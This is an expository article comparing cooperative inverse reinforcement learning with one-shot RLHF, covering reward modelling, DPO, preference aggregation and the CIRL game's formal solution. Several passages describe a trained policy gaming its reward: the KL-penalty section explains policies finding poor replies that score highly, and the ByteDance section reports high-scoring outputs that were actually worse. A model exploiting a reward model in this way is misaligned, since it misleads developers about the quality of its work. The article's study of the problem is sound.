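# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and one-shot RLHF compared

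## What the two methods are for and what "one-shot" means

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both address the problem that people cannot write down everything they want from AI systems as a precise objective. In CIRL, which researchers also call an assistance game, a person and an AI system work on a task together, and the system infers what the person wants from their actions during the task. In one-shot RLHF, developers first collect human judgements and fit a model to them, then keep that model fixed while they train the system against it.

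Writing the objective by hand goes wrong even in simple cases. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. For other tasks, it is unclear how to write an objective at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where the objective would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings.

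Suppose the head of a small charity spends six weeks using an AI assistant to write a report for her board. She starts with a vague request, deletes some of the assistant's text, rewrites other parts, and sometimes explains why.

Under one-shot RLHF, raters hired by the developer made the judgements that shaped the assistant before she opened the file. They read pairs of replies to other people's requests and marked the better one. Her edits and complaints reach the assistant only as text in the conversation. The assistant may respond well to that text, but nothing she does changes the objective it was trained on.

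Under CIRL, the assistant would start the first week with several guesses about the report she wants and a probability for each. Every deletion or remark would shift those probabilities. Before drafting the longest chapter, it might ask who will read it, or it might write the chapter and wait for her corrections if making them takes her little effort. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built something close to this on top of a language model. Their assistant keeps a small set of hypotheses about the user's intent, written in ordinary sentences, and reweights them as messages arrive. It asks a question only when it estimates that asking will lead to a better result than acting at once, even after accounting for the burden of asking. They tested it on ambiguous questions and household planning, with a second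 language model playing the user, so the results don't prove that the six-week version works.

### The vocabulary both methods share

Both methods build on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the route that led there. In the charity example the state is the draft plus the conversation so far, and an action is the assistant's next edit or message. A policy is the rule by which the assistant picks that action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total

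$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary RL starts from a reward function and looks for a policy. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that she values coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with this approach. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot should help her get coffee, not adopt her reward function and try to get coffee for itself. The harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes she behaves efficiently, which is a poor way to teach. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would stop to show it where the spare coffee is and explain what to do about a pot left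 on the hot plate. CIRL is their attempt to allow for this kind of teaching.

What the person wants enters the mathematics as a hidden quantity, the reward parameters, written $\theta$. With part of the situation hidden, the assistant's problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The assistant cannot see $\theta$, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the possible values. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the standard terms: the prior is the belief at the start of a step, and the posterior is the belief after the assistant has observed the human's action. Bayes' rule connects them:

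$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b_{\text{old}}(\theta)\cdot P(\text{human action}\mid \text{state},\theta).$$

Suppose the woman wants either a short, plain charity report or a long, technical one, and the assistant gives each a prior probability of 0.5. She deletes a paragraph on methods. Assume that someone who wants the short report would do this 80% of the time, and someone who wants the long one 20% of the time. The posterior probability that she wants the short report is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and a second deletion of the same kind raises it to about 0.94. The 80% and 20% figures are a human model, an assumed link between what a person wants and what she does. If they were swapped, the same two deletions would raise the probability that she wants the long report to about 0.94.

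Offline learning uses an existing dataset, while online learning takes in new data as the system runs. The terms are confusing in this field because the new data need not come from a person. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) distinguishes offline from online training by whether the responses exist beforehand or come from the model during training, so an "online" run in this sense can finish without any new human judgement.

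A network can keep updating its belief about what a person wants after its weights are fixed. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained a building assistant for the game Minecraft entirely with a simulated human. The trained network then inferred which house real players had in mind from the blocks they placed and broke. An RLHF-trained chatbot also adapts to the conversation, but the two differ in what their training rewarded. Laidlaw and colleagues scored their assistant on progress towards a hidden goal over a whole session, whereas they note that comparison data for language models usually come from conversations that differ only in the last reply.

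### Where the two methods came from

Assistance games go back to work on software that helps people at a computer. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced hidden-goal Markov decision processes, in which the assistant can see a person's actions but not the goal behind them. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed the idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* and tried it on folder navigation, where the user clicks through directories towards a location unknown to the assistant, which predicts the destination and offers shortcuts. The user picks a goal at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end. The model represents her habits as probabilities of taking each action given the state and the goal, so she is mathematically part of the environment.

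In their 2016 definition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the human and the robot as two players who receive the same reward, but only the human knows how the game assigns it. This gives her a reason to teach, since an action that is slightly worse for the immediate task can lead to more reward later if the robot learns more from it about what she wants. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this group and another with introducing assistance games, under different names.

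RLHF in its modern form dates from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They list earlier attempts to learn from ratings and rankings, and present their contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. A network fitted to those choices then supplied the reward. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

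Developers later applied the method to text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names work on summarisation in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022 as landmarks. On instruction-following tasks, people preferred the InstructGPT models to much larger models without this training.

The two lines of research were closer at the start than they are now. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a specific instance of CIRL in which the human may do nothing except state preferences. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, the default by 2022 was to fit a reward model to human preferences and run RL against it. That approach had no human acting alongside the AI and did not explicitly account for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. The retrospective, written by someone who had worked on a variant of CIRL as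 a student, concludes that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

The complaint about difficulty is now somewhat weaker. Earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, while the Minecraft game has more than $10^{400}$. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues run their assistant on ordinary language models with no extra training. Still, a block-building game and a clarification routine are much narrower than a general-purpose assistant.

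### Four differences that usually come bundled

CIRL and RLHF each combine at least four design choices that a designer can make separately, though comparisons tend to treat each method as a whole.

In one-shot RLHF, human input stops before deployment. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, object to this kind of arrangement because people give their input when they are most uncertain about what would help the agent. But CIRL does not require human input during deployment either. The 2016 CIRL paper includes an apprenticeship version, in which the human and robot take turns during a learning phase and the robot then acts alone during deployment. Getting continual input from a person is also different from allowing for their preferences to change. The original definition holds the reward parameter $\theta$ fixed for the whole game, but *Provably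 Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets it differ from round to round, so keeping it fixed was a modelling choice.

The two methods also differ in whether they keep a single estimate of the reward or a distribution over possible rewards. One-shot RLHF normally produces one reward model, fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one option. Training then uses the model's scores as the reward, without tracking how uncertain each score is. CIRL keeps the whole distribution. Christiano and colleagues used an approach between these two. They typically trained three reward predictors on different samples of the comparisons, used the average of their outputs as the reward, and showed people the clips on which the three disagreed most. They called this way of choosing clips a crude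 approximation, and it made results worse on some tasks.

Keeping a full belief about the reward helps mainly while the person can still give input. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the deployment phase of the apprenticeship game, where the robot learns nothing more about the reward, its optimal policy is the one that maximizes the mean reward under its belief. An assistant that is 80% sure of the short report and can't find out more can do no better than act on the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards.

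The two methods also give the human different roles. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the person in RLHF as an "exogenous source of feedback", meaning a rater who marks finished replies from outside. In an assistance game, the person acts in the same environment as the assistant, so when she deletes a paragraph she both improves the report and gives the assistant information. Recent assistance-game systems follow the 2016 definition less strictly. Both Laidlaw and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues fix a model of how the human behaves and then look for the assistant's best response to it. This is close to Fern and colleagues' arrangement, and it loses much of the purpose of having a second player, because a human whose behaviour is fixed in advance cannot adjust her teaching to the assistant.

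The last choice is whose preferences count. Commercial RLHF draws on a pool of raters, so the charity director gets an assistant tuned to some blend of the raters' tastes. CIRL as first defined has one human. RLHF can also model one person's judgements. In the 2017 experiments, one of the paper's authors supplied all the human comparisons for two of the simulated robots. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending CIRL to groups of people whose objectives may compete.

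If an assistant built as an assistance game beats one trained on ratings, the cause might be continued input from the user, the assistant's belief about what the user wants, the shared environment or the focus on one user. An experiment that changes all four together cannot show which one made the difference.

### One-shot RLHF as an idealised case

One-shot RLHF runs the pipeline once. Developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model, freeze it, train a policy against it and deploy the result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) treats data collection, reward modelling and policy training as a single iteration, and adds that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) commonly comes first.

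Real projects often depart from this idealised case. In the 2017 experiments, comparisons kept arriving while the policy trained, and the reward network changed in response. Laboratories that train language models often repeat the whole cycle with fresh judgements of the latest model's outputs, which is called iterated RLHF. In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the pipeline is "rarely a single pass". The idealised case still describes much of what users encounter, because each repetition produces a new version of the assistant. If no new version arrives during the charity director's six weeks, she is using an assistant trained on judgements that other people made before she began.

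## How one-shot RLHF turns comparisons into a reward model

One-shot RLHF starts with a language model writing several replies to the same request, which raters then choose between. To train the model on those choices, developers have to turn them into a number that an algorithm can increase.

### Collecting the comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered its data for InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive content. The supervised fine-tuning data had about 13,000 prompts with example answers, and the reward model data had 33,000 prompts with ranked answers. The RL stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so only the reward model scored the policy's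 outputs.

For each prompt in the ranking set, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training. They also dropped ties, although the rating interface encouraged contractors to mark replies of similar quality as tied.

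The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. To save money, the team usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so most disagreements went unrecorded. Most of the ranked prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models, and the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted. The instructions changed during the project. Contractors prioritized helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

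InstructGPT wasn't strictly one-shot, because some of the comparisons were between replies from policies already trained with RL. Most were between replies from supervised models.

### Fitting the reward model

The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between a choice and a reward. For a request $x$ and two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

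The difference between two rewards is therefore the log odds that a rater picks one reply over the other. Whether people really choose this way is a separate matter, which belongs with the assumptions about the person. The reward model itself is typically the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Call its weights $\phi$. Developers choose $\phi$ by maximum likelihood, which means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the loss

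$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the reply the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. The loss is close to zero when the network scores the chosen reply far above the rejected one, and it grows when the network has them the wrong way round.

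Suppose the request is for a report to a charity's board. Reply A is short and plain, reply B is long and technical, and raters prefer A in 80 of 100 comparisons. Write $d$ for the reward of A minus the reward of B. The log-likelihood of the data is

$$80\ln\sigma(d) + 20\ln\sigma(-d),$$

and its derivative is $80 - 100\,\sigma(d)$. Setting that to zero gives $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, so $d = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

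The comparisons determine only the gap between two drafts' scores, so scores of 5 and 3.61 fit the data as well as −2 and −3.39. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the request changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The score therefore has no natural zero that would mean "acceptable", and two dreadful drafts can have the same gap between them as two excellent ones. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

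If A wins all 100 comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap $d$ grows, so no finite gap is best. In their analysis, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a penalty on large rewards to deal with this. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model for a single pass over the data because further passes quickly overfitted it.

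As a check, the researchers split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate. This is decent evidence that the models had learned something the contractors shared, though the same company had hired and instructed all of them for the same job.

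### Training the policy against the fixed score

With the reward model frozen, the developer trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty for moving away from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

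$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two policies match, and it rises as the new policy writes replies that the old one would rarely write.

The penalty exists because raters saw replies from the reference model or a similar one. The reward model has no training data on very different text, so a policy that produces such text can find poor replies that score highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves some variety in the replies. InstructGPT used a small coefficient, $\beta = 0.02$. At that setting, making a reply ten times as likely as it was under the reference model lowers its reward by $0.02 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.05 units, while the reward gap between A and B in the example is 1.39.

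Each episode of InstructGPT's RL stage consisted of one customer prompt, one reply and one score from the reward model. A clarifying question might well have scored highly, since the instructions for the final evaluations told contractors to value a request for clarification when a prompt was too confusing. But the training had no way to credit the question for leading to a better answer later in the conversation.

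The objective has an exact solution, which makes the effect of $\beta$ easy to see:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With only two replies to choose from, the trained policy's odds of writing A over B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is A's reward minus B's. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and $\beta = 1$, the odds are 4 to 1, so the trained policy writes A 80% of the time, which happens to match the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one. The raters' judgements are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of $\beta$ is what turns a clear preference into a near-certainty.

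The trained policy also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy produced the short draft only 10% of the time, then with $\beta = 1$ the trained policy would produce it about 31% of the time, even though raters chose it 80% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference model can pass on its bias in this way even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

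### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets from comparisons to a policy in one training step. It begins by solving the formula for the best policy the other way round, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply to the request, and computing it is far too expensive. Bradley-Terry, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same request, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how much likelier training has made a reply. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

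$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)\Big].$$

DPO gives the same result in the 80-to-20 example. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when 0.1 times the log odds of A over B equals $\ln 4$, which means odds of about a million to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, rewards written in this form can represent any preferences that Bradley-Terry can. DPO therefore makes the same assumptions about people as training a separate reward model does. It still uses a fixed batch of comparisons, fits one reward for everybody and assumes that choices follow Bradley-Terry, and it gives the charity director no more say than she had before.

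DPO changes the engineering by removing the separate reward model and the need to sample from the policy during training. When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare model summaries with human-written ones, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, and those from the standard RL algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), won 57%. However, their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which DPO does worse than training against a reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also points out that DPO's implied reward is undefined for replies the reference model would never write, and unreliable for replies it is very unlikely to write.

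### When the raters want different things

If a short report beats a long one in 80 of 100 comparisons, the choices could come from one person who wavers, or from 80 people who always want the short report and 20 who always want the long one. Fitting the reward model gives the same result in both cases.

If we pool the judgements of 60 raters who always want A and 40 who always want B, the fitted gap is $\ln(60/40) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. This looks like mild indifference, though every rater has a consistent preference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, the odds of A are $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, so 98% of users get A, the short report, whichever they prefer. Xiao and colleagues consider the extreme case of a 51% to 49% split with no penalty. The best policy then gives the majority's answer every time, which they call preference collapse.

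To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety in the replies, chosen so that the best policy reproduces the proportions implied by the reward model. In tests on two small language models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29% and 41%.

It isn't obvious that a policy should copy those proportions. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe, which nobody wants an assistant to assert in half of its answers. Even on pure matters of taste, copying the proportions can satisfy fewer people. Suppose 60 people in 100 want A and 40 want B. A policy that gives A at random 60% of the time and B otherwise satisfies 52 of them on average (60% of 60 plus 40% of 40), while always giving A satisfies 60.

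The 40 would do better if the assistant could tell who was asking. The reward model reads the request along with the reply, so if some requests mention a panel of technical advisers, it can learn a different gap for those. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as who is asking when the request gives no clue. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, and the few who need it lose a great deal. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 units, but the information loses 80 comparisons in 100 because a comparison records only which reply someone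 prefers, not how much is at stake for them.

With more than two replies, the result may not even follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the options, the standard fit ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats the others. For example, suppose the developer samples a third draft, C, that is longer and more technical still. The 60 raters rank the drafts A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. Draft A beats each of its rivals 60% of the time. Draft B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model now ranks B first, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. Adding C reversed the order of A and B even though no rater changed their mind about those two drafts.

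This makes the reward model a kind of voting system. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of machine learning systems that aggregate preferences, An and Du (2026) note that designers can end up with a Borda-like rule even when they intend to stay neutral about whose preferences should win. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters, like voters, can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

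### What the standard fit leaves out

The reward-model loss takes only a request, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. The developer may have recorded much more, but standard training does not use it.

The reward model also doesn't account for when each comparison was made. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that old comparisons count as much as new ones, so a real change in taste looks like random error in the labels. If every rater switched from preferring A to preferring B halfway through a long project, the pooled data would show a 50-50 split and the model would give A and B the same reward, although no rater was ever indifferent between them. The paper proposes a loss that gives recent comparisons more weight.

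Training the reward model also discards the rater's identity, so it can't detect patterns in one person's choices. In the InstructGPT data, most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, so it would have been hard to tell taste from carelessness even by going back to the records.

The fit also gives no margin of error. The fitted gap is 1.39 whether A wins 8 of 10 comparisons or 80 of 100. A conventional 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 1.9 with 100 comparisons, but from about −0.2 to 2.9 with ten. With ten, the data can't rule out that raters slightly prefer B. A CIRL agent's belief would be wider after ten observations than after 100. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the labels lose detail too, because a rater who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure produce the same training example.

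### Preference data alongside verifiers and AI judges

More recent pipelines use several sources of reward. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at ByteDance for models of roughly 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. For tasks with checkable answers, the pipeline uses verifiers, such as a sandbox that runs the policy's code. For other tasks, it uses a generative reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements of paired outputs. This model compares the policy's reply with a reference answer and returns a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good.

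The Bradley-Terry model is still used, but now to pick the best of several samples from the supervised model as the reference answer when no correct answer is known. During RL, the verifiers and the generative reward model score the policy. Shen and colleagues found that verifiers were the hardest to fool, followed by the generative model when it had a known correct answer to compare against. The generative model was easiest to fool when its reference was a sample that the Bradley-Terry model had picked.

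They also tried adding five million prompts to the original one million, but performance did not improve. About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, which should have meant that the policy was beating its references. But when the team read the outputs, many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references. Keeping only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts and starting RL on coding and mathematics worked better. This is one company's account, based on its own test sets, but it shows how an RLHF run can use six times as many prompts without anyone making new preference judgements.

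AI judges can also replace the raters. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model produced the comparisons and people supplied only a written rubric. Hahami and colleagues think AI judges can provide better labels, because a developer can ask for a confidence score and train on a value such as 0.51 or 0.99, whereas a human rater's click would have recorded only a win. Only more human judgements can establish whether a judge's score of 0.51 matches how people's preferences would actually split.

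Verifiers avoid that problem, but only where a program can verify the result. Code can check whether the figures in the charity's accounts add up, but not whether the board will find the report too long. The reward for that part would still have to come from a model of somebody's preferences.

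## How a CIRL agent infers preferences while it acts

One-shot RLHF completes its estimate of the reward before the policy starts training, whereas a CIRL agent keeps revising its estimate while it works.

### The 2016 definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a game between a human and a robot who always receive the same reward. They write it as

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

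where the superscripts $H$ and $R$ stand for the human and the robot.

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of world states, which both players can see. $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the two players' sets of available actions, which can be quite different. In the charity example, the director deletes paragraphs and makes remarks, while the assistant drafts chapters and asks questions. The probability of each next state, $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, depends on the current state and both players' actions.

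The set $\Theta$ contains the possible reward parameters. The reward function $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ assigns a number to each combination of state, actions and parameter value. Only the human observes $\theta$. Both players know $P_0$, the probability distribution over the first state and $\theta$, so they start with a common prior. The discount factor $\gamma$ works as in any Markov decision process.

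Under the definition, $\theta$ is static and is drawn once, before anyone moves. Representing a director who changes her mind in week three therefore requires a different model.

In CIRL, the AI receives the same reward as the human. This differs from the principal-agent problem in economics, where an employer has to motivate a worker who has their own desires. A CIRL agent can pursue the wrong goal only because it lacks information. CIRL needs no separate bonus for teaching or learning, since a better-informed AI earns more reward for both players.

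Both players receive the reward, but the AI doesn't observe it. In the formal definition, the AI's policy takes only past states and actions as input. If the AI could observe the reward after each step, it could often infer $\theta$ from a few rewards. Because it can't, the human's actions are its only evidence about what she wants, apart from anything the starting state reveals.

### One round of play

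In the general definition, both players choose their actions simultaneously. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* uses the turn-based version, which makes the order of events easier to follow.

A round starts with the AI holding a belief $b_t$ over the possible values of $\theta$. The human can calculate this belief too, because she knows the prior and has seen the same history. She takes an action $a^H_t$, and the AI updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

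$$b_t^+(\theta) = \frac{b_t(\theta)\,\pi^H(a_t^H \mid s_t, b_t; \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b_t(\theta')\,\pi^H(a_t^H \mid s_t, b_t; \theta')}.$$

The AI then chooses its action using the state, her action and its updated belief. Together, the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward that both players receive. The updated belief becomes the prior for the next round.

The term $\pi^H$ is the human's policy, which serves as the human model. It depends on $b_t$ as well as $\theta$, because the human may choose her action with the AI's current belief in mind.

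In the charity example, two deletions raised the probability that the director wanted a short report from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.94. Suppose the AI has to write the next chapter. A chapter of the right length is worth 10 and one of the wrong length is worth 0. The AI can first ask her which length she wants. She will answer truthfully, but the question takes up time worth 1 to her.

Before any deletions, writing the chapter at once has an expected value of 5, while asking first gives 10 − 1 = 9. After one deletion, writing a short chapter is worth 8, so asking is still better. After two deletions, writing a short chapter is worth 9.4, so the AI should write it without asking. The AI's belief and the rewards determine when it should ask, so nobody has to program a rule for that.

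### Reducing two players to one

The solution to a CIRL game is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises their expected total reward. Games in which the players share a reward but have different information belong to a class called decentralised POMDPs. These are extremely hard to solve in general because each player may have private observations, so each has to consider what the other has seen, what the other believes about the first player's observations, and so on. The known algorithms take doubly exponential time.

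CIRL avoids most of this because the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact by imagining a coordinator who sees what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the AI an action and gives the human a decision rule, which specifies an action for every possible $\theta$. In the charity example, the rule might be that the director deletes the methods paragraph if she wants a short report and leaves it in if she wants a long one. She then takes the action that the rule specifies for the length she wants.

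The coordinator is a single agent facing an ordinary POMDP. The POMDP's hidden state consists of the world state and $\theta$, so it has $|\mathcal{S}| \times |\Theta|$ possible values, or 20,000 with 1,000 world states and 20 possible preferences. By the paper's Theorem 1, for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same discounted reward.

Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the proof. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies by issuing the matching rules and actions. Conversely, each player can run a private copy of the coordinator and carry out its own part of the instructions, so the coordinator can't achieve anything the two players can't.

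The AI can act optimally using just the current state and its belief about $\theta$, because every POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the agent's belief about the hidden state. Both players can see the world state, so the coordinator is uncertain only about $\theta$, and it has the same evidence about $\theta$ as the AI.

### Why the problem stays hard

The reduction keeps the number of hidden states manageable, but it gives the coordinator a huge number of actions to choose from. Each one includes a complete decision rule for the human, so there are

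$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |\mathcal{A}^R|$$

of them. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a cooking game. A human and a robot prepare a meal together, and only the human knows which recipe she wants. At each step, both can prepare one of three ingredients or do nothing. With two recipes, the coordinator has $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ actions. With six, it has 16,384.

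Malik and colleagues avoid listing the decision rules by planning backwards from the end of the game. At each point, the algorithm already has a plan for how the robot will respond to anything the human does. Since the human knows $\theta$, the algorithm can work out her best action for each recipe directly from that plan. It then needs to search over only the robot's actions, and they prove that the result is still optimal.

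In a game with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one solved a six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. The new method also drops the assumption that the human always picks the best action. It works with any model in which her choices depend on the reward she expects from each action. These are still toy problems, and attempts to scale to large games rely on approximations.

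Removing the exponential factor still leaves a POMDP to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes even the improved methods as too slow to run while a robot is helping someone. Planning far ahead is only part of the difficulty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies repeated games in which each round has just one human action and one reply from the assistant. Even then, five possible preferences and four actions for each player give 262,144 pairs of policies.

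The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a long-run reward of more than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. The proof assumes that two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are different, as most theorists believe. The paper also gives algorithms that reach this limit, although its assistant has the advantage of seeing the reward after each round. The limit applies to the worst case, and individual games can be much easier.

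### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game small enough to solve by hand to show how the human's behaviour and the AI's inference depend on each other. It is an apprenticeship game with a single action in each phase. The human makes two items, which can be two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The AI sees what she made and then produces 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. The parameter $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much she values paperclips relative to staples. For $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples, the reward is

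$$\theta p + (1-\theta) q.$$

The AI starts with a uniform prior, so every value of $\theta$ is equally likely.

The AI moves last, so it makes sense to start with its choice. The paper's Theorem 2 is the result that once the human has stopped giving information, the AI's best policy maximises reward for the mean $\theta$ under its belief. Here the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta p + (1-\theta)q] = \bar\theta p + (1-\bar\theta) q,$$

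where $\bar\theta$ is the mean. Ninety staples are worth $90(1-\bar\theta)$ and 50 of each are worth 50, so the AI should make staples if $\bar\theta$ is below 4/9. By symmetry, it should make paperclips if $\bar\theta$ is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

The mean may not match any preference the human could actually have. If the AI knew that she wanted either only staples or only paperclips, with equal probability, the mean would be 0.5 and the AI would make 50 of each, although she would have preferred 90 of one kind. This is still the right choice given what the AI knows, because 50 of each is worth 50 to her in either case, while guessing has an expected value of 45. For the same reason, one-shot training loses little by using a single average reward when the human will give no further input.

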